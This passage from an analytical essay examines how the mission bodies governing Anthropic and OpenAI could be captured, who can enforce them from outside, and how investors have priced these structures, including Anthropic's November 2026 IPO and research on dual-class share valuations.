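A threat to the company's survival could influence even trustees who are independent and well informed. Investors can't easily cut off Anthropic's funding at present. According to thezvi, the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can pay only if its revenue keeps growing. The managers who signed these contracts may not have meant to pressure the Trust, but the contracts make a long pause far more dangerous for the company, and trustees who want one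 will have to consider whether Anthropic could survive it.

The stockholders' override gives the founders and employees another way to pressure the trustees. They may never need to use it, because the trustees may avoid decisions that would provoke an override.

### Vetoes and committees

A trust with a veto raises the same questions about how its trustees are chosen and whether they have a financial stake. It has the advantage of being well informed, because the company has to bring it evidence before a release, but it also deals with management often. A trust that answers 20 requests a year negotiates with the same executives each time, and every refusal strains a relationship that the trustees may want to preserve. The executives can also link one request to another, for example by offering the safety team more staff if the trust approves a release this month. This would be harder to do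 with a body that only elects directors, because it has less to trade. Rotating the trustees who handle requests and publishing the reasons for each decision would both help.

A mission committee is only as independent as the board that appoints it. Inside Philanthropy still lists Nakasone as a member of the SSC. If D'Angelo and Seligman have also stayed since 2024, Christiano's arrival brought the committee to five members, three of whom vote on the company's board. Those three would be able to outvote Kolter and Christiano on whether to halt a release.

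The SSC would be much harder to capture if most of its members, not just the chair, had to be separate from the company's board. But only two such directors are available, so the Foundation would have to cut the committee to three members or recruit more people like Christiano.

The members' duty to serve only the mission helps a little against capture, because a vote to protect revenue would breach it. But a member can nearly always give a safety reason for the same vote.

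### Who can enforce the arrangement from outside

A captured mission body is unlikely to sue anyone, so outside enforcement matters most once capture has happened.

At OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can take the Foundation to court without owning shares, and OpenAI has no say in who holds either office. Under the 2025 agreements, the leaders of the Foundation and the company must also meet regularly with the attorneys general's offices, and the company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain had found no such report by September 2026, though the first was not yet due. But voters elect both attorneys general, and a future one might take less interest.

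A PBC's stockholders can sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit, and Anthropic's listing made it much easier for them to qualify. While the company was private, they needed 2% of the stock, which would have been worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation The Standard reported before the listing. Now they need only $2 million of stock. A charity or a few employees who thought the directors were neglecting safety could own that much, but so could a hedge fund that thought the directors were too cautious. Either would find it hard to win because the duty is so loose.

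Stockholders of OpenAI Group PBC still need to hold 2% of its shares, because the company is not yet listed. The Foundation qualifies for this right through its ordinary shares. If it sold them all, it would lose the right but keep its far stronger power to replace the directors.

At Anthropic, the right to sue the trustees belongs to the company and to groups of large, long-standing stockholders, as Morley and colleagues explain. If the founders captured the trustees, the company would have no reason to sue, because the founders run it.

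Attorneys general can enforce charitable trusts, so one might try to intervene by arguing that the Trust's purpose is charitable. This would be hard to argue because the trustees must also consider stockholders' profits. Outsiders can't assess the argument properly while the trust agreement is private. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as opaque.

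Public supervision depends on what kind of organisation holds the power, whether that power is a board majority or a veto. A charity with a veto over releases would answer to an attorney general, just as the OpenAI Foundation does. A company that wanted both Anthropic's phased majority and OpenAI's outside supervision could give the special stock to a charity whose directors had no stake in the company.

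### How few people it would take

One way to compare the forms is to count the people who would have to agree to disable them. If a body has $n$ members and can act only when more than half of them vote in favour, the number who can stop it by refusing is

$$b = \lceil n/2 \rceil,$$

or half of $n$, rounded up. That is six of eleven, three of five, or two of four.

A veto is harder to capture when silence counts as refusal, because the company then needs a majority of the trustees to consent. With four trustees, the company would have to win over three to get consent, but only two to stop the trust from replacing a director.

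The table assumes that every member attends and that a simple majority decides. It uses membership as of October 2026 and five members for the SSC. Private rules might change some of the numbers.

| Form | Example | Smallest group that could disable it | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full appointment power | OpenAI Foundation, eleven directors | Six directors | Refuse to replace the company's directors |
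| Phased majority | Anthropic's Trust, four trustees | Two trustees | Refuse to replace the Trust's directors |
| Phased majority | Anthropic's Trust, four trustees | Half of the board's nominating committee | Refuse to approve a seventh director, which leaves the Trust with three of six votes |
| Minority seats with vetoes | A hypothetical trust, four trustees | Three trustees | Consent to every release |
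| Minority seats with vetoes | U.S. Steel's golden share | One person, the US president or his designee | Consent to whatever the company asks |
| Mission committee | OpenAI's SSC, five members | Three members | Refuse to halt a release |
| Mission committee | OpenAI's SSC, five members | Six Foundation directors | Replace the committee's members |

Capturing the OpenAI Foundation would take the most people, but its six directors with commercial ties would be enough, and all six sit on the company's board. Nothing suggests that they vote as a group. Anthropic's two trustees would be harder to win over because they have no stake in the company, and filling the fifth seat would raise the number needed to three. But the founders don't need to persuade any trustee if they control the nominating committee. Anthropic's present structure therefore protects well against capture by investors but poorly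 against capture by its founders.

Among bodies with equally independent members, a veto that treats silence as refusal is the hardest to capture, because a captor has to win active support for each release. But the veto covers only the decisions on its list, and a captor who controlled the rest of the company could do a great deal of harm through decisions that don't need the body's consent.

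## Which forms will investors accept?

Investors cannot influence a mission body that resists capture. They have reason to fear that its decisions will cost them money or throw the company into turmoil without warning, and that they will have no vote to correct either problem.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus, according to NDTV Profit, that pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value. Investors could lose more if the company refused to be sold than if it released a product late. Gadinis told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022. Musk paid about 38% more than the share price before he disclosed his stake. The directors of a PBC can turn down such an offer to protect the mission, and the stockholders then lose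 the premium.

Turmoil is harder for investors to foresee. OpenAI's investors learned of Altman's dismissal after the board had decided on it, and within days most of the staff had threatened to leave.

Without a vote, investors can do little about either problem. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) asks what shareholders could do if Anthropic's management was not up to its task, and answers "Nothing". The company also does not expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future. An unhappy shareholder can sell, but probably only after the price has fallen.

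### Why vetoes may be easier to price

An investor can estimate the cost of a veto by going through the list of reserved matters. If the trust has a chance $p_i$ of withholding consent on matter $i$ in a given year, and a refusal would cost the company $L_i$, the expected yearly cost is

$$C = \sum_i p_i L_i.$$

Suppose a company worth $200 billion makes four major releases a year. An investor thinks the trust has a 10% chance of delaying each one, by two months on average, and that each month of delay costs $500 million. The expected cost is 4 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $400 million a year. If the true chance is 30%, the expected cost is $1.2 billion a year, still less than 1% of the company's value.

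A mission body that controls the board can cause the same delays and can also take actions that nobody listed in advance. A 1% yearly chance of a crisis that halves the company's value adds $1 billion to the expected yearly cost, and a 5% chance adds $5 billion. The OpenAI crisis is only one case, far too little evidence to choose between those figures. A cautious investor will assume a chance near 5% and offer less for the shares.

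Investors have less reason to prefer a veto to board control if the veto is broad. An AI company's income depends on its next model, so a trust that could block every release indefinitely would have almost as much power over investors' money as one that controlled the board. Veto holders can also charge for their consent, as two investors at Footprint allegedly did, for a combined $45 million.

Buyers outside AI have accepted lists of vetoes. Nippon Steel paid $55 a share for U.S. Steel, the price it had agreed to in 2023, before the golden share existed. But it needed the government's approval, so its only alternative to the vetoes was no deal. Unilever accepted the authority of the Ben & Jerry's board over the brand in 2000 and still ended up in court. Venture investors at least know how such lists work, because they demand vetoes for themselves. No leading AI developer has raised money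 with a safety veto as its mission body's main power, so there is no price to compare. AI investors have instead put very large sums into companies where a mission body appoints directors, a power that should be harder to price than a veto.

### What OpenAI's investors asked for

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, the investors received convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes would convert only if OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company and lifted its cap on investors' profits. If it did not restructure within two years, the investors could ask for their money back.

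On 27 December 2024, OpenAI's board published a plan under which the nonprofit would no longer control the company. The for-profit business would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would control its own operations. The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set with the help of independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to run charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

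The argument for the plan was that OpenAI needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity. The demand for conventional equity covered two complaints, one about the profit cap and the other about the nonprofit's control. Under a cap of ten times, an investor that put in $100 million could never receive more than $1 billion, however valuable OpenAI became.

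The plan also required putting a price on the control the nonprofit would give up. In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board refused. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and may have wanted to obstruct the restructuring, so the bid is a poor measure of what control was worth. Still, the bid made it harder for the nonprofit to accept a low price.

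OpenAI's next funding round also had a condition. In March 2025, SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. The total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year, and two attorneys general were still reviewing the restructuring.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, despite the complaint about that control. The company would still become a PBC, with investors and employees holding ordinary stock. It would also still remove the profit cap, which met the complaint about the cap.

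SoftBank went ahead anyway, saying in December 2025, two months after the recapitalization, that it had completed its investment, including a last payment of $22.5 billion. By March 2026, OpenAI reported a valuation of $852 billion after another funding round, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. That was more than five times its valuation in October 2024, when investors had expected the nonprofit's control to end.

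Investors seem to have cared more about uncapped shares than about removing the nonprofit. OpenAI's claim about what investors needed also may not be reliable, because its managers would have gained freedom under the December plan. But investors had fewer choices by May 2025. The attorneys general could have gone to court to stop a complete separation, and an investor who walked away would have given up a stake in a company whose value was rising quickly. Investors may have disliked the nonprofit's control but accepted it to keep the deal.

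### Private money under Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic never proposed ending its Trust, and investors put money into the company while the Trust's power grew. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026, according to its prospectus, as quoted by thezvi. About $127 billion of that came after November 2024, when the Trust was due to gain its board majority. One round raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

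These investors had protections that buyers of the public stock lack. According to loops, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, and anti-dilution provisions took effect if that director did not approve certain new share issues, such as those for employee option plans. Stockholders could also override the Trust. The private rounds therefore show that investors would pay for shares in a company with a mission body they could collectively overrule. They are weaker evidence that investors would accept a mission body that outside investors cannot remove.

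### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic called its capital and governance structure "novel" on the first page of its S-1, filed on 26 October 2026. Anthropic also told investors that no public company had a directly comparable structure, according to UA.News. It warned that the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders had voting power that did not depend on how much of the company they owned, and that their interests might differ from those of other stockholders.

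Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list of warnings does not mean the company expects those risks to come true. But the warnings do give buyers notice, so a stockholder who loses money because the Trust's directors delay a model will find it hard to claim that the company hid the possibility.

Investors also lose some protection because Nasdaq exempts Anthropic, as a controlled company, from its rules requiring a majority of independent directors and an independent compensation committee, and from its rule on director nominations. Anthropic still needs an independent audit committee.

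The Trust exists partly to check management, yet its power to elect directors allowed Anthropic to put its president on the nominating committee. The exemption from the ordinary rules is optional, so a charter could require a company with a mission body to follow them. That would remove one of investors' better-founded objections without weakening the mission body. Anthropic does have a lead independent director, Reed Hastings, according to The Standard.

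### The November 2026 offering

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, up from the 825 million first planned, at a price above its original range. The closing price in the table comes from *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), and the other figures come from *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026). The valuations include employee options and similar rights, and all but the offer-price valuation are estimates scaled from that one.

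| Stage | Price per share | Approximate valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Range set on 10 November | $70 to $78 | $1.3 to $1.4 trillion |
| Offer price, 18 November | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | Just over $97 | $1.8 trillion |

The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, making it the largest initial public offering on record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of stock in a private placement. All six make chips or sell computing power, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. They have commercial reasons to support a customer, so their purchases are weak evidence of what they think of the Trust.

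Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, even though US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day. The rise is weak evidence that investors approved of the structure, because new shares usually rise on their first day. Underwriters tend to price them below what the market will pay. Anthropic's gain was close to the long-run average for US offerings, which Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who tracks them, puts at just under 20%.

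Investors may also have expected the Trust to do little. thezvi reads the prospectus as downplaying Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Amodei's tone was different in a message released after trading began, when buyers in the offering had already committed their money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to take "as long as is necessary" to train and deploy AI systems, and not to give in to business or political pressure.

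### What funds and advisers said

Professional investors seem to have treated governance as a minor issue. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), investment managers asked few questions about governance. The article also quotes Fried's view that the Trust had been "watered down". If he is right, investors accepted a weaker mission body than the one Anthropic announced in 2023, and their lack of concern is less useful for predicting how they would treat a strong one.

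Analysts had expected governance to matter more. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status "could cause some investors to discount the stock". Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 but thought the details could move it anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range for any item on its scorecard. The unknowns included whether the founders would take control and whether the Trust would keep its status.

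The clearest objections from a large investor came from Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees pension funds with $330 billion in assets. He urged Anthropic to pause its offering until it had dealt with the safety and security of its technology, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. He did not object to the mission, and said in Head Topics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* that a PBC could in theory help balance safety and growth. But he said Anthropic's version "keeps full power in the hands of the seven founders" and leaves shareholders no way to hold them to account.

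Levine objects to the founders' share, and he might well have preferred a Trust with more power over them. A pension fund that invests in the whole economy for decades also has reason to fear an AI disaster, which could damage everything else it owns. Some investors may therefore value a mission body's caution, even if others would pay to avoid it.

SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, also urged caution over the offering and separately asked Goldman Sachs, one of the underwriters, to postpone it.

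Advisers on shareholder voting have long opposed permanent founder control. Institutional Shareholder Services, whose recommendations many funds follow, has generally advised investors to vote against directors at companies with unequal voting rights unless those rights expire within seven years of listing. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, has asked for the same limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that index funds have also resisted founders' special shares at other companies. At Anthropic, a protest vote could embarrass the directors but not remove them, because the Trust and Founder LLC between them decide every election.

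### How markets price unequal votes

Economists have studied companies with unequal voting rights for decades, mostly dual-class companies, in which founders or their families hold shares with extra votes. The central measure in this research is the wedge, the gap between a controller's share of the votes and its share of the profits. A controller with a large wedge bears only a small part of the losses from its own bad decisions.

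*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) examined US dual-class companies from the mid-1990s to 2002. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits, and less when insiders had more votes or a wider gap between their share of the votes and their share of the profits. *What's in a Vote?* (Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, 2008) found that newly listed dual-class companies sold for less relative to their fundamentals than single-class ones, both at listing and for at least five years afterwards. Their later returns were not unusually low, which suggests that the buyers had paid a fair price and the sellers had borne the cost of the structure.

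Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018) that dual-class companies were valued more highly than similar single-class ones when they listed, but that this advantage disappeared six to nine years later. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in 2018 that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent dual-class shares traded at a significant discount to those whose dual-class structure had an expiry date. Investors may trust a founder to control a young company but have less trust in that founder, or an heir, as the company ages.

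If that pattern holds at Anthropic, a good first day of trading is a poor guide to the share price in 2033. The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. The gap between the founders' voting power and their ownership is also wide. Their roughly 1.7 billion Class A shares are about 9% of the company, counting all options, but carry more than half of the votes on general matters.

The Trust's position is more extreme, since it elects most of the directors and has no claim on the profits. But the dual-class research may not apply to it in the same way. Investors in a family-controlled company worry that the family will enrich itself through high pay or favourable deals. Trustees without shares can't use stock to enrich themselves in this way, but they might give up profits for the mission, which these studies did not measure.

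Denmark offers a closer comparison, because foundations control several of its large listed companies. Thomsen and Rose, in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), found that these companies performed no worse than other listed Danish companies. This suggests that control by a body without ordinary owners need not hurt a company's performance. But the result may not carry over to an AI developer, because a foundation that owns a brewery, for example, seldom has to choose between its purpose and releasing a new product.

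### What a share price can hide

To measure a governance discount, one would have to know what the same shares would be worth without the mission body. If that value is $V$ and the market price is $P$, the discount is

$$d = 1 - \frac{P}{V}.$$

Nobody knows $V$ for Anthropic. According to The Tech Portal, Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 a share, while Melius Research set a two-year target of $155. An investor who wants to earn 12% a year would pay about $124 today for a share worth $155 in two years. A closing price of $97 is therefore a 5% premium to Morningstar's estimate but a discount of about 22% to the $124 implied by Melius's target. Both firms may also have already allowed for governance in their figures. A governance discount of 10%, worth more than $150 billion across the whole company, could easily go undetected within that range.

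Investors also had few alternatives. OpenAI was still private and has a mission body of its own, so anyone who wanted shares in a leading AI developer could not choose a similar company with ordinary voting rights instead. Some buyers will acquire shares automatically because they track indexes. Levine's office expected the city's funds to become long-term holders this way once Anthropic joined the indexes they track, and the company could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days.

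The supply of shares was also small. The 980 million on sale were about 7% of those outstanding, and most existing holders cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days, or 365 for the founders and the largest holders. A small supply can keep the price high because only the most enthusiastic investors need to buy. As more shares reach the market, less enthusiastic investors will have to buy them.

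A low price would be just as hard to interpret. Bankers and investors had discussed a valuation of $2 trillion in early October, and the offer price implied $1.5 trillion. The prospectus came out in between, but so did news of slower third-quarter growth, and the founders' control became public at the same time as the details of the Trust. No one can tell from the price whether investors disliked the slower growth, the founders' control or the Trust.

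Companies can raise money on a very large scale while a mission body appoints most or all of their directors, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. Their example does not show that they raised it as cheaply as they otherwise would have, or that a less sought-after company could get the same terms. A smaller developer competing with several others for the same investors might find it much easier to get them to accept a short list of vetoes than a board majority.

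OpenAI's listing, which could come in 2027, should provide another market price for a company controlled by a mission body. But Daily Sabah reports that eight US states have sued OpenAI, alleging that it concealed risks and failed to put adequate safeguards in place. A disappointing price could therefore reflect the lawsuits as easily as the OpenAI Foundation's control.
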